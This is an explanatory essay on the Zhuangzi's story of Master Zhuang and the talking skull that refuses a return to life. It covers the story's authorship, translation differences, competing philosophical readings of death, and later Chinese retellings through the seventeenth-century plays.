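# Zhuangzi and the Skull: Refusing a Return to Life

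## What happens in the story, and where does it come from?

The *Zhuangzi* is a Chinese philosophical classic made up mostly of short stories and dialogues. It and the *Laozi* are the two founding books of Daoism, whose followers value spontaneity and distrust settled opinions about what is good and bad. In a story in chapter 18, a traveller falls asleep with his head on a human skull. The skull appears in his dream and tells him how well off the dead are. The traveller offers to have it restored to life, and it refuses.

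The traveller is Master Zhuang, which is what "Zhuangzi" means. The character is based on a real thinker of the fourth century BCE, Zhuang Zhou, about whom historians know very little. Sima Qian, who wrote a short notice of him some two centuries later, reported that he came from Meng and once held a post in a "lacquer garden" there. The stories add nothing reliable about his life. Robert Eno (2010), in *Zhuangzi*, advises readers to assume that every tale in the book is fiction and that its author expected nobody to believe it. The character also doesn't always speak for the book's philosophy. Burton Watson (2013), in *The Complete Works of Zhuangzi*, warns that Master Zhuang sometimes plays a fool bound by convention, and that readers have to judge which opinion in a dialogue is the wisest.

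### Authorship and date

A catalogue from the Han dynasty lists a *Zhuangzi* in fifty-two chapters. The scholar Guo Xiang, who died in 312 CE, removed what he thought inferior or spurious and kept thirty-three. He arranged these in three groups: seven Inner Chapters, fifteen Outer Chapters (8–22) and eleven Miscellaneous Chapters. Every modern edition descends from his version. The Inner Chapters are traditionally attributed to Zhuang Zhou himself.

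Chapter 18 is an Outer Chapter, and most scholars assign it to followers of Zhuang Zhou. A. C. Graham (1981), in *Chuang-tzu* (an older spelling of Zhuangzi), holds that none of the Outer Chapters can plausibly be his. Graham files chapters 17 to 22 under "School of Chuang-tzŭ", and thinks an editor grouped pieces by several writers there around the themes of the Inner Chapters. The titles are one clue, since those of the Inner Chapters sum up a theme in three words, while an Outer Chapter usually has a two-word label taken from its first sentence. Chapter 18's title, *Zhile* ("perfect happiness"), comes from its opening question, though it also suits the contents. Eno also presumes that other authors inserted the tales about Master Zhuang. These tales are a weaker clue, since the Inner Chapters tell stories about him too, including the famous one in which he dreams of being a butterfly.

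Some scholars question the whole division. Esther Klein (2011), in *Were there “Inner Chapters” in the Warring States*, argues that the seven Inner Chapters were not the core of the book in Sima Qian's day, and may not yet have existed in their present form. The first unambiguous evidence for an intact group of seven comes from Lu Deming, a scholar of the sixth and seventh centuries CE, who compared the editions he knew. If he was right that one of them was the text in the Han catalogue, the group goes back to the first century CE, still some four hundred years after Zhuang Zhou. Liu's *Classifying the Zhuangzi Chapters* uses linguistic and historical evidence to defend an objective chronology of the chapters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi* entry treats Zhuang Zhou's authorship of even the Inner Chapters as a hypothesis. Klein's doubts, if they hold, leave scholars without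 the secure body of Zhuang Zhou's own writing against which they have measured chapters like this one, but they do not show that he wrote the skull story.

No one can date the story precisely. Graham places the book's writings between the fourth and second centuries BCE, while Watson allows that parts outside the Inner Chapters may be several centuries younger. The story was in circulation by the time of the poet Zhang Heng (78–139 CE), who wrote his own version.

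Whoever wrote it, the story has much in common with the Inner Chapters. Graham finds physical confrontation with death and mockery of mourning rites both in those chapters and in the tales about Master Zhuang, but very little of either in other Daoist literature. His examples include the nap on the skull.

### The road to Chu

Master Zhuang is travelling to Chu, a large state in the south, when he sees an empty skull, dried out but still whole. He taps it with his horse whip, asks how it came to this, and offers five guesses. Perhaps its owner was greedy for life and lost all sense of reason. Perhaps his state fell and he died under the axe. Perhaps he did something wicked and could not bear the disgrace to his parents, wife and children. Perhaps he died of cold and hunger. Or perhaps his "springs and autumns", the usual Chinese phrase for a person's years, had simply run out. Then Master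 Zhuang pulls the skull over, puts it under his head and goes to sleep.

At midnight the skull appears to Master Zhuang in a dream and says he talks like a *bianshi*. James Legge translates this as "orator" in *Perfect Enjoyment*, his Victorian version of the chapter, while Watson and Graham use "rhetorician". The word contains *bian*, disputation, which Graham glosses as distinguishing between right and wrong alternatives. It is a fair description of Master Zhuang's speech, since he has just listed several alternatives. The story never reveals which guess was right. The skull complains that all of them concern the entanglements of the living, which the dead no longer have. It asks whether he would like to hear about death, and he says yes.

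The skull says that the dead have no ruler above them, no subjects below them, and none of the tasks of the four seasons. They are at ease, with the span of heaven and earth for their springs and autumns, and even the joy of a king on his throne could not surpass theirs. The text's phrase is "a south-facing king", because Chinese kings sat facing south. Master Zhuang's fifth guess had been that the man's springs and autumns ran out, but in the skull's account they now have no end that anyone could reach.

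Master Zhuang does not believe the skull. He asks whether it would want him to get the Master of Fate to bring its body back to life, with bones, flesh and skin, and to restore its parents, wife, children, neighbours and friends.

The Master of Fate, Siming, is the deity who allots each person's lifespan. Chinese Notes' *Selections from Zhuang Zi*, an online reader for students of the classical language, describes him as keeping ledgers of these lifespans. The *Nine Songs*, ritual poems from the Yangzi valley, the region Master Zhuang was heading for, include hymns to a Greater and a Lesser Master of Fate. People of the period also told stories of the dead returning to life. In 1986 archaeologists at Fangmatan, in the north-west, found a manuscript about one such man, named Dan, in a tomb that they date to 239 BCE. So the proposal is less whimsical than it may sound to a modern reader. Master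 Zhuang claims no power to revive the skull himself, and is asking what it would want if Siming could be persuaded to do so.

Master Zhuang offers the dead man a body and the people from his former life. He does not offer freedom from work or rulers, or protection from dying again. Nor does he promise to protect him from the axe, disgrace or hunger, which he had guessed might have caused the man's death. He seems to think that flesh and family are enough to persuade the skull to return.

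The translations also differ slightly about the family. In Watson's version, the Master of Fate would return the dead man *to* his parents and his old home, which suggests that they are still there. In Legge's, the dead man would get back his father, mother, wife and children. The skull is so dry that his parents have presumably died too, so Legge's version would be a much larger gift, because it would mean bringing several people back to life.

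The skull frowns deeply, wrinkles its brow, and asks how it could throw away the joy of a king and take up the toil of human life again. The story ends there. Master Zhuang does not reply or wake up, and no narrator says who was right. Readers have disagreed about that ever since.

### Joy, or only rest?

A good deal hangs on what exactly the skull claims to have. If death only spares it some burdens, then a life with fewer burdens might have tempted it. If it enjoys something, Master Zhuang would have had to offer something better. The three translators differ most on these phrases:

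| | Legge | Watson | Graham |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is absent, besides rulers and subjects | "phenomena of the four seasons" | "chores of the four seasons" | "toils of the four seasons" |
| The condition of the dead | "tranquil and at ease" | "with nothing to do" | "untrammelled" |
| What the skull would be giving up | "the enjoyment of my royal court" | "more happiness than that of a king" | "the joy of a king on his throne" |

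In Legge's translation of the first line, the dead seem to be outside the seasons altogether, while in Watson's and Graham's they are only free from the year's work. The Chinese word *shi* ordinarily means affairs or business, which favours the later translations. The skull's refusal also favours them, because the skull objects to toil.

The second line shows how easily a translator's word choice can affect whether the dead seem to feel anything. "Tranquil" describes a state of mind, while a thing can be "untrammelled" without feeling anything. Legge writes "our years" and Graham writes "we last out", but the Chinese sentence has no pronoun to indicate who, if anyone, lasts.

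The skull nonetheless speaks of enjoyment, twice using the word *le*, joy or happiness. It first says that a king's joy could not surpass the condition of the dead, which strictly allows that the two could be equal. When it refuses to return to life, it speaks as if the king's joy were its own, to keep or throw away. Watson's translation adds "more" to this line, which is not in the Chinese and makes the skull sound surer of its advantage than it is.

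The skull never describes a pleasure such as company, an activity or something to look at. Apart from the ease and the immense length of time, it mentions only things that are absent. It is therefore unclear what the skull is enjoying, but anyone who reads its joy as simple relief has to explain why it uses the word *le* (joy) at all. The opening of the chapter bears directly on this problem.

### The rest of chapter 18

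The author begins the chapter by asking whether perfect happiness (*zhile*, the same *le*) exists, and whether there is any way to keep oneself alive. The author then goes through what the world honours: wealth, rank, long life and a good name. The rich wear themselves out piling up more than they can use. People of rank lie awake wondering whether they are managing things properly. Worry is born along with a person, so someone who lives to be old and muddled has only worried for longer. Good men save others but fail to save themselves. The author's example is Wu Zixu, a minister who kept warning the king of Wu about a neighbouring state until the king forced him to kill himself in 484 BCE. The author adds, however, that without that stubbornness Wu Zixu would have had no name at all.

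The author says he cannot tell whether what people chase is really happiness, and that he himself is neither happy with it nor unhappy. He proposes *wuwei*, "inaction", as true happiness. Watson explains the term as acting without purposeful striving for gain, not as forced stillness. Most people would find inaction bitter, which leads to the paradox that perfect happiness is without happiness. The author argues that heaven and earth do nothing and that everything grows out of their inaction.

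After the chapter's opening, the skull's list of absences seems less evasive. If the highest happiness has none of the usual contents, a state without rulers, subjects or chores might qualify. Watson's phrase "with nothing to do" also suggests a link to inaction, although the Chinese phrase there is not *wuwei*. But the two passages differ on the value of life. The opening treats staying alive as worthwhile and recommends inaction partly because it comes closest to ensuring that, while the skull has no interest in being alive.

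Jordan (2015), in *Zhuāngzǐ*, counts five anecdotes after the opening, and the skull's is the third. In the first, Master Zhuang's wife has died. His friend Hui Shi, a logician, comes to offer condolences and finds him sprawled on the ground, drumming on a tub and singing. Hui Shi reminds him that she lived with him, brought up his children and grew old, and says it would be bad enough not to weep, let alone sing. Master Zhuang answers that he did grieve at first. Then he thought back to the time before she was born, when she had no life, no bodily form, and not even *qi*, the breath or energy that the ancient Chinese thought everything was made of. *Qi* emerged from a formless jumble, form from *qi*, and life from form, and now one more change had brought death, just as the four seasons follow one another. She was lying peacefully in a vast room. He stopped sobbing because going on would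 show that he did not understand fate.

Zhuangzi says that his wife's death belongs to a sequence, not that she is happy or better off. The fate he accepts here is *ming*, which is also what the Master of Fate, Si-*ming*, is in charge of. Zhuangzi stops weeping out of respect for *ming* in this anecdote, but two anecdotes later he proposes to have the deity reverse it for a stranger. That looks deliberate if a single author planned the chapter, but it may be an accident if, as Graham supposes, an editor put together pieces by different hands.

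Before the skull story is a short scene among burial mounds, in which a growth appears on a man's elbow. He says he does not resent it, because life is borrowed, and life and death are like day and night. The skull story is followed by a conversation about a sea bird that died because a marquis treated it as a guest, and then by a passage about a second skull.

Liezi, another Daoist sage, is eating by the roadside when he notices another skull, this one a hundred years old. He pulls the weeds aside, points at it and tells it that only the two of them know it has never died and never lived. He then asks two questions. The first is hard to interpret. Legge has him ask whether the skull really finds nourishment in death, while Watson, following the Chinese scholar Yu Yue, has him ask whether it is really unhappy. The second is clearer, and asks whether Liezi himself is really enjoying life.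 The skull doesn't answer either question, and Liezi doesn't offer it anything.

The chapter ends with a fantastic natural history in which each creature turns into or gives birth to the next. The sequence passes through grubs, butterflies, birds and leopards until horses produce human beings, who go back into the workings from which all things come. No dead man in the sequence returns as himself to his old parents and neighbours.

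## Does the story say that death is better than life?

The skull clearly thinks death is better than life. It says that even a king's joy is no greater than its own, so an ordinary life must rank lower. But the author need not share the skull's view. The skull speaks in a dream, and Zhuangzi, its only listener, doesn't believe it.

### Taking the skull at its word

On the simplest reading, the author agrees with the skull, and the way he tells the story gives this some support. The skull has been both alive and dead, while Master Zhuang has only been alive. It also has the last word, and Zhuang has no answer to its refusal. The author probably didn't want the skull to look foolish, since he gave it the better lines.

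In a chapter of *New Visions of the Zhuangzi*, edited by Livia Kohn (2015), Agnė Budriūnaitė counts this among the *Zhuangzi*'s stories that seem to glorify death. She contrasts them with others that favour nourishing life, most prominently in chapters 3 and 4.

The Inner Chapters contain something close to the skull's view. In chapter 6, two men sing to the corpse of a friend, and Confucius, a frequent character in the book, remarks that such men see life as a swollen pimple and death as its draining. In the same chapter, the dying Master Lai says that nature gives him toil in life, ease in old age and rest in death. In *Death in the Zhuangzi*, Pengbo Liu (2022) takes this remark as a hint that death may even be better than life, because it relieves people of life's burdens.

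Neither passage goes as far as the skull, however. Confucius describes an attitude that other people hold. Master Lai adds that what makes his life good also makes his death good, so he must think his life is good, whereas the skull says nothing good about life.

Readers who take the skull literally also have to explain why it gives Master Zhuang no advice. If death surpasses a king's happiness, he loses something every day he stays alive. Yet the skull only declines to come back to life and never suggests that he should hurry to die.

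### Neither life nor death

Many readers have thought that the book's real teaching is to regard life and death as equal, so that a wise person prefers neither. Guo Xiang edited the surviving text and wrote what Lynn, in *The Multifaceted Advice of the Zhuangzi*, calls its earliest complete philosophical commentary. He reportedly rejected the view that Zhuang Zhou loved death and hated life. The objection is natural, since loving death is as much a preference as clinging to life. Someone who regarded the two as equal would have no more reason to refuse life than to beg for it.

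Many other passages in the book support treating life and death as equal. The "Genuine Human Beings" of chapter 6 neither delighted in being alive nor hated death. Chapter 5 lists life and death alongside failure and success, hunger and thirst, and cold and heat, as changes that follow one another like day and night and should not disturb anyone's peace of mind. In chapter 23 a man goes alone to see the sage Laozi, who asks why he has brought such a crowd, and the man turns round to look for it. Watson explains that the crowd is the man's baggage of conventional ideas, including those of life and death.

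In a comment on the butterfly dream that Budriūnaitė quotes, Guo Xiang compares the change between life and death to yesterday's dream giving way to today. He writes that only stupid people think they know that life is delightful and death is sad. He also says that someone in one state knows nothing of the other, just as the dreaming butterfly knows nothing of Zhuang Zhou.

The skull doesn't fit Guo Xiang's account, because it remembers life well enough to compare it with death and firmly prefers death. A defender of Guo Xiang could say that the author makes the skull argue so strongly for death to counter Master Zhuang's strong preference for life. That is possible, but nothing in the story shows how far the reader should move towards the skull's view.

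Guo Xiang may also be an unreliable guide to the author's intentions. Lynn, who followed Guo's commentary in translating the whole book, describes it as a coherent system largely of Guo's own making and says that it turned the book into a treatise on statecraft. Guo therefore had a reason to make the skull agree with the rest of the book that the story's author may not have shared.

Budriūnaitė thinks the book as a whole criticises thinking in opposites, even though this story seems to favour one of them. On her account, the book doesn't deny that living and dying are different, only that the difference is absolute. She compares opposites to the spokes of a wheel, which point in different directions but are equal when seen from the empty centre. In this picture the sage belongs at the centre, but the skull seems to be on one of the spokes.

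How serious this conflict is depends on who wrote the book. Budriūnaitė deliberately treats it as the expression of one tradition with a single implied author, so she has to deal with the conflict. If Graham is right that several writers contributed, there may be no conflict, because a follower of Zhuang Zhou could have viewed death more favorably than his master did.

Budriūnaitė also reports the view of the philosopher Kuang-ming Wu, who does place the skull at the centre. Wu thinks that because the skull is empty, it lies between life and death and is cut off from neither, which is why it can feel joy and can frown. This explains the frown well, but it explains the refusal to return to life less well, because a skull connected to both life and death would have no obvious reason to object to either.

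### Are there good reasons to be calm about death?

Even if equalising is the book's main teaching, a reader may wonder why anyone should accept it. Liu distinguishes three themes in the *Zhuangzi*'s discussion of death, which he calls cosmic, holistic and sceptical. He argues that none of them, as it stands, gives sufficient reason to be calm about death.

The cosmic theme is that death is one more natural change, which is how Master Zhuang comes to stop weeping for his wife. Liu replies that natural and inevitable things can still be terrible. Earthquakes and pandemics are natural, and people reasonably fear them and mourn the harm they cause. Many people today believe that they are a small part of nature and still dread death. To become calm about it, they would also have to embrace whatever nature does, and Liu finds no argument that would lead them to do so. He suspects that the early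 Daoists relied on an assumption modern readers don't share, that the Way (Dao), understood as the course of natural change, is the only source of value.

The holistic theme is that life and death depend on each other, so nobody can sensibly value one and condemn the other. Liu answers that two things can be inseparable without being equally good. Parents can tell the joys of raising a child from the miseries, even if they could not have had the joys without the miseries. Amy Olberding argues that people can fully enjoy their friends and families only if they recognise that death may take them away. Liu finds this too strong. Young children enjoy themselves without thinking about death, and a husband who fears that his wife will leave him has a fragile marriage even if both are immortal.

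Fraser, in *Xunzi versus Zhuangzi*, reaches a similar conclusion from a close reading of Master Lai's remark. Translators often have Master Lai argue that he must think well of his death because he thinks well of his life and the two are a single process. Fraser suspects a fallacy of composition, because valuing one part of a process doesn't commit anyone to valuing all of it. He prefers a translation in which life and death are both good because each has a place in the course of nature.

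Even so, Fraser points out that the book elsewhere treats "wandering", a free and skilful way of moving through the world, as a basic good, and that death seems to end anyone's ability to wander. One can reply that this ability was always part of the Dao and that death merely returns a person to the Dao. But Fraser thinks that people accept this reply because they find the outlook ethically or aesthetically attractive, and that no argument could compel them to accept it.

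These objections don't apply directly to the skull, because it says that it is better off dead, not that death is natural or that life would be impossible without death. If the skull is right, anyone would be calm about becoming happier than a king. Master Lai's calm is much harder to achieve. When a friend at his bedside wonders aloud whether nature will turn him into a rat's liver or a bug's arm, Master Lai answers that anywhere he goes will be acceptable.

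### Stillness

Chai (2016), in *On Pillowing One's Skull*, centres on the skull story in comparing the *Zhuangzi* with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger thought that death is a possibility to be anticipated, and that anticipating it properly frees people for a death that is authentically their own. Chai argues that the *Zhuangzi* also treats death as a possibility, but does so because death reveals the entanglements of being. He takes death to be a kind of nothingness that embodies the Dao, which is naturally still, empty and quiet. In his reading, Master Zhuang lays his head on the skull and realises that life is only a pillowing of death.

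Chai's interpretation fits some of the details very well. The skull accuses Master Zhuang of talking about entanglements, and its list of absences makes more sense if emptiness is itself good.

But this skull criticises Master Zhuang's way of talking, boasts about its situation and frowns at his offer, so it is not especially still or quiet. Master Zhuang also shows no sign of realising anything, since his only response to the speech is disbelief. The comparison with Heidegger is loose in one respect too, because Heidegger is concerned with how people face their own deaths, and Master Zhuang asks only about someone else's.

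Chai's view doesn't require death to be better than life. A living person can be still and quiet, and the opening of chapter 18 recommends inaction to the living. If stillness is what makes death valuable, there may be ways other than dying to get what the skull has.

### Rulers, work and a tortoise

Perhaps the skull objects only to the kind of life people led in its society, not to being alive. Its praise of death begins with the absence of rulers, and its last words are a complaint about toil.

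A story in chapter 17 makes this reading attractive. Master Zhuang is fishing when two officials bring him an offer of high office from the king of Chu, the same state he is travelling to when he finds the skull. He keeps hold of his rod and mentions a sacred tortoise, three thousand years dead, that the king keeps wrapped up in his ancestral temple. He asks whether the tortoise would rather be dead and have its bones honoured, or be alive and dragging its tail in the mud. The officials say it would rather be alive. Master Zhuang tells them to go away, because he is going to drag his tail in the mud.

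The tortoise story counts against the view that the book prefers death. Master Zhuang's argument works only if the officials agree that a humble life is better than a grand death, and they agree at once. The two stories are compatible, though, if the thing to avoid is service to rulers. The dead tortoise still belongs to a king and has a place at his court, while the skull lies by the road and belongs to nobody. On this view, the living tortoise and the dead man have both escaped serving a ruler.

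Still, the tortoise story compares a free life with an honoured death, not with the free death that the skull describes. Master Zhuang also offers the skull family and friends, not a position, and it turns them all down without mentioning them. If it objected only to rank, it could have asked to go home and live quietly. Instead it refuses the toil of human life, a phrase broad enough to cover a household as well as a court. It also measures its happiness against a king's, which is a strange choice for someone who thinks rank is worthless.

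The social reading explains why the skull first mentions being free of rulers and work, but not why it rejects the whole offer of a return to life. The story also leaves open whether the skull would have accepted a life without rulers or work.

### A feast for a sea bird

The next story in chapter 18 suggests another way to understand the skull's refusal. Confucius tells it because he is worried about his student Yan Hui, who has gone to lecture a ruler about the sage kings of the past. A sea bird lands outside the capital of Lu, and the marquis welcomes it to his ancestral temple with wine, court music and the meat of oxen, sheep and pigs. The bird looks dazed and miserable, eats and drinks nothing, and dies in three days. The marquis's mistake was to give the bird what he would have enjoyed himself.

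Master Zhuang may be making the same mistake. He values flesh, family and neighbours, so he assumes that a skull would too. In his chapter of Kohn's volume, Fraser discusses a more general version of this point from chapter 2 of the Zhuangzi. A sage called Wang Ni observes that people, fish and monkeys sleep in different places, eat different food and have different standards of beauty, and he doubts that he could identify anything all creatures agree is right. If the dead are as different from the living as fish are from monkeys, life can be good for the living and death good for the dead, and neither is better overall.

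The sea bird is good evidence that whoever wrote or edited this part of the chapter cared about well-meant gifts that suit the giver and harm the receiver. But the skull's case differs in an important way, because the bird was still a bird when the marquis fed it, while the skull, if it accepted, would become a living man again. He would have a living man's needs and tastes, and a feast might suit him. The sea bird shows that Master Zhuang shouldn't have presumed to know what the skull wanted, but not that the man would have been unhappy once he was back.

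### Lady Li's tears

The most famous doubts about death in the book are in chapter 2, one of the Inner Chapters. A character called Changwu Zi asks how he knows that loving life is not a delusion, and whether in hating death he is like someone who left home in childhood and has forgotten the way back. He then tells of Lady Li, a border guard's daughter, who cried until her collar was soaked when her captors carried her off to a foreign court. But once she was sharing the king's bed and eating his fine meat, she regretted her tears. Changwu Zi asks how he knows that the dead don't regret having clung to life.

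The skull could almost have been written to answer him, since it has known both life and death and would not go back. Both stories also mention a king, whose luxuries Lady Li comes to share and whose joy the skull claims to have.

But Changwu Zi, unlike the skull, is asking a question rather than making a claim. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Death, Self, and Oneness in the Incomprehensible Zhuangzi*, points out that Changwu Zi never says he is wrong to hate death, only that he might be. Lady Li's example can't establish more than that. She was alive when she changed her mind, and she could compare the palace with her old home because she remembered both. Her case applies to the dead only if they can also remember and compare, and Changwu Zi doesn't know whether they can.

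The same speech contains a warning about dreams. Someone who dreams of drinking wine may weep in the morning, and someone who dreams of weeping may go out hunting. Master Zhuang hears about the happiness of the dead in a dream, and the story ends before he wakes up. A reader who remembers the warning from chapter 2 will hesitate to believe what the skull says about death.

This makes the sceptical reading the best fit for the story as a whole. The skull argues confidently for death, but nobody can check its claims, and Master Zhuang expresses the doubts. That is enough to unsettle a reader's assumption that life is better, but not nearly enough to prove that death is. However, the skull itself shows no uncertainty, and Master Zhuang raises no further doubts after it refuses, which weakens the sceptical reading. Readers have to bring much of the scepticism from chapter 2, which may be by a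 different author.

Schwitzgebel would not expect these views to fit together. In the Inner Chapters alone, he finds three attitudes: wanting to live out one's full years, valuing life and death equally, and hating death while wondering whether one should. He thinks that Zhuang Zhou was simply ambivalent, as many people are, and let it show. The skull's open preference for death would add a fourth attitude, from outside the chapters Schwitzgebel discusses.

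Scepticism is also the last of the three themes in which Liu looks for a reason to be calm. He has defended a version in which doubt makes people less committed to any single way of seeing a death. A mourner can then feel that a loss is terrible without thinking this is the only correct way to feel, and may find new ways of valuing the person who has died. But Liu concedes that doubt doesn't have to work like this, and that many people become more frightened when they don't know what death will bring. Lady Li's story suggests that death might turn out better than expected, but the same uncertainty means that it might turn out worse.

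## How did later writers change the offer and the answer?

In the *Zhuangzi*, the dead man has no name, Master Zhuang asks him whether he would like to live again, and the life he offers includes the man's family as well as his body. Later writers changed all of this. By the seventeenth century Master Zhuang was reviving the dead man without asking him, and in a version from the 1930s the dead man comes back without even his clothes. Idema (2012), in *Free and Easy Wanderings*, traces these changes through poems, plays and ballads. Chinese writers alluded constantly to the fables in the *Zhuangzi*, but he finds that this is the only one they developed into longer stories and plays.

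### Master Zhuang's own bones

The best-preserved early retelling is a rhapsody (*fu*, a form that mixes verse and prose) attributed to Zhang Heng (78–139), a poet, scientist and official. The narrator, who shares Zhang's name, has travelled to the ends of the earth when he finds some bones by the road and questions them. The bones belong to Master Zhuang. Zhuang explains that his mind roamed beyond the ordinary world, but he could not save himself and died when his years ran out.

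In Zhang's version, Master Zhuang, who didn't believe the skull in chapter 18, makes the skull's speech himself. Zhang may have thought that the skull spoke for the philosopher, which would make him an early supporter of the literal reading. Or he may just have found it funny that a sceptic dies and learns the skull was right.

Scholars disagree about whether the conversation is a dream. In Idema's account, Zhang naps on the skull and meets its soul in his sleep, as in chapter 18. Sano (佐野), in *含冤髑髏* ("The Wronged Skull"), summarises the rhapsody without mentioning a nap or a dream, and Yang (阳) (2010), in *汉魏六朝辞赋与志怪* ("Rhapsodies and Tales of the Strange"), treats it as a meeting between a man and a ghost. The ending supports Sano and Yang, because the voice stops, a ghostly light goes out, and the narrator gives orders to his servant without first waking up. If he was awake, the warning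 about dreams in chapter 2 of the *Zhuangzi* doesn't apply to him, and readers have one less reason to distrust the dead man.

The offer is more elaborate than the original. In Arthur Waley's translation, which appears with an abridged Chinese text in China Heritage's *Rhapsody for a Skeleton 髑髏賦*, the narrator proposes to plead at the five sacred mountains, pray to the gods of heaven and earth, and then fetch the dead man's ears from the north, his eyes from the south, his feet from the east and his heart from the west. The Chinese has "belly" where Waley has "heart". It also labels each direction with a trigram, one of the eight three-line figures of the *Book of Changes*, and an ancient appendix to that book pairs these four trigrams with the ear, the eye, the foot and the belly. So the narrator talks as if each part of the body had returned to the region of the cosmos where it belongs,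 and he means to collect them.

He offers only to repair the body, whereas the offer in chapter 18 would also bring back family and neighbours.

The answer also changes, as Master Zhuang no longer claims a joy that a king could not surpass. He says that death is rest and life was toil, and asks whether water freezing in winter is any better than ice melting in spring. A living person is like the ice, which loses its shape when it melts, though all the water is still there and can move again. A similar thought consoled Master Zhuang after his wife's death. But neither state is better for the water, so Zhang has to rely on the reader's preference for spring over winter to present melting as an improvement.

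Master Zhuang also describes death as a kind of safety. The people in legend with the sharpest sight and hearing can't see or hear him. The good kings Yao and Shun can't reward him, the tyrants Jie and Xin can't punish him, and tigers and swords can't hurt him. He counts the loss of rewards as an advantage, which fits his earlier remarks calling rank lighter than dust and praising hermits who refused it. He is more consistent about rank than the skull in chapter 18, which compared itself to a king.

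Scholars have connected the rhapsody with Zhang's own career because of its contempt for rank. Yang follows a biographer who places it late in Zhang's life, when the disorder of the times had made him weary and he wanted to retire. The standard phrase for an official's request to retire was "begging for one's bones", which fits a rhapsody about a skull. Sano cites a modern editor who tentatively dates the rhapsody to 137. The editor admits that the date is unknown and infers it from the weariness with office in the rhapsody itself, so the date isn't independent evidence that Zhang was writing about his career.

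Master Zhuang's answer has a difficulty that the original skull's didn't. He says he has become one with nature and has neither feelings nor desires, but he has just turned down an offer, called it hard to accept and explained why his present state is preferable. We might expect someone with no desires to find life and death equally acceptable, as the dying Master Lai did in chapter 6.

The narrator raises no objection. He has his servant wrap the bones in a silk scarf and cover them with dark earth, and he weeps and makes an offering at the roadside. Master Zhuang did none of this in chapter 18, where he had used the skull as a pillow. The narrator's tears are hard to reconcile with what he has just heard. Perhaps he doesn't believe the dead man is at peace, or perhaps he would mourn him anyway.

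### A funeral instead of a life

Sano explains that to Zhang's readers, a skull lying by the road suggested someone who had died a bad death and had nobody to perform the burial rites. There were many such people. During a drought in 108, an official named Zhou Chang collected and buried the bones of more than ten thousand strangers who had died near Luoyang, the capital. The histories report that rain followed at once.

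Three more writers took up the subject in the third century. The poet Cao Zhi wrote a prose *Discourse on the Skull* which, Sano confirms, also has a conversation with the skull and ends with a burial. Only two short phrases of Li Kang's rhapsody survive, about a dim soul that suddenly takes human shape. In the surviving lines of Lü An's rhapsody, the narrator promises the dead man seasonable clothes, a coffin and a tomb, and the skull stirs in response. He is offering a decent funeral instead of a return to life, and this time the dead man seems to want the offer.

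The dead in the ghost stories of the period also want things. In one that Sano discusses, a woman with a thorn in her eye appears in a maid's dream and asks her to pull it out. The maid finds a skull with grass growing through the eye socket, clears the grass, and discovers a pair of gold rings. In another, a man buries a skull he finds, and about half a year later its ghost takes him to a feast that the dead man's family is holding for his soul. The ghost runs away in fright when he sees his murderer come in. The skull in the *Zhuangzi* says that the dead are free of the entanglements of the living, but these two ghosts still have pains, relatives and enemies, though neither asks to come back to life.

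After the third century, poets lost interest in the talking skull. Idema thinks the spread of Buddhism may be one reason. Buddhists thought a great deal about decaying corpses, but for them a skeleton was only one stage on the way to annihilation.

### The skeleton as a warning

By the twelfth century, the talking skull had become a complete, silent skeleton. Wang Zhe, who founded the Quanzhen ("Complete Perfection") school of Daoism, wrote many poems about skeletons he met by the roadside. In one that Idema translates, Wang can't tell whether the dead person was a man or a woman. He would like to ask what happened, as Master Zhuang did, but sees no point, because the mouth is full of mud and the eyes full of sand.

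Wang also reverses one of the skull's main claims. The skull in chapter 18 said it was free of the business of the four seasons, but Wang's skeleton counts the seasons for ever, "lonely and alone", while the wind and rain beat on it and herd boys knock it about. Wang blames the dead person, who he says failed to practise self-cultivation in earlier lives and fooled around like a monkey. He then tells the living, old and young, to come to their senses.

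His disciple Tan Chuduan (1123–1185) is harsher still. In his "Song of the Skeleton" he tells the bones that they are ugly because their owner loved women, wine, meat and money, and wore himself out. He warns that a human body is hard to obtain and that life hangs by strings, like a puppet. The song accompanied one of the skeleton pictures that Wang and his followers painted and showed to patrons and converts.

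These preachers told their audience that anyone who gave up worldly desires in time could pursue eternal life. They offered the skeleton nothing, because it had wasted its chance. This reverses the skull's view that the dead are better off, but Wang had no higher opinion of ordinary life than the skull did. He called people who had not converted "walking corpses, living skeletons". He valued human life because it was an opportunity to escape both ordinary life and death.

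By the middle of the thirteenth century, Master Zhuang had taken over the preacher's part. In a play by Li Shouqing, he drums on the tub for his wife, turns down an invitation to court and laments a skeleton. Only one set of songs from the play survives, so no one knows whether he also revived the skeleton. He doesn't revive it in a set of songs by Lü Jingru from the early sixteenth century. Lü expands the five guesses of chapter 18 into nine songs of questions, after which Master Zhuang buries the bones in a deep hole and wishes the dead man a free and easy existence as a ghost.

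### Revived without being asked

By the early seventeenth century, the revival had become a familiar part of the story. Idema suspects that the revival drew on an older legend about Laozi and his servant Xu Jia, whom Laozi had made from a pile of bones. When Xu Jia demanded an enormous sum in back pay, Laozi took away the talisman that kept him alive, and he collapsed into bones again.

The earliest dated version about Master Zhuang is a scene from the play *Sack of Skin*, in an anthology printed in 1611. Master Zhuang finds a skeleton outside Luoyang. Over eighteen songs, he asks about its sex, name, home, profession, morals and manner of death, but he never asks whether it wants to live. He then remarks that saving one life is better than building a seven-storey pagoda. He replaces four missing bones with willow branches, puts an elixir in the skeleton's mouth and tells it to wake up.

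The dead man is Zhang Cong, a murdered traveller. He thanks Master Zhuang for saving his life, then immediately asks for his luggage, umbrella and money so that he can go home. He threatens to go to the magistrate if he doesn't get them, and then does so. In court, Master Zhuang proves his story by giving Zhang Cong another pill and spitting water on him, which turns him back into a skeleton. Master Zhuang rises into the clouds, and the magistrate is so impressed that he decides to resign and take up religion.

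Zhang Cong is grateful to be alive and impatient to resume his life, and the playwright faults him for greed. Richey (2015), reviewing Idema's book of translations *The Resurrected Skeleton*, writes instead that the revived man recoils in horror from the suffering of another human life. That description matches the skull's original answer, but it doesn't fit Zhang Cong.

The playwright clearly wants the audience to side with Master Zhuang, who did a stranger an enormous favour and was sued for it. But one can also feel some sympathy for Zhang Cong. He had been murdered and very probably robbed, and Master Zhuang was the only person there when he woke up. The magistrate never looks into the murder. Master Zhuang also treated the life he gave as something he could take back, and he took it back to win the case. Zhang Cong, who owed his life to someone else's kindness, was much less protected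 than Zhuangzi's skull, which could refuse the offer.

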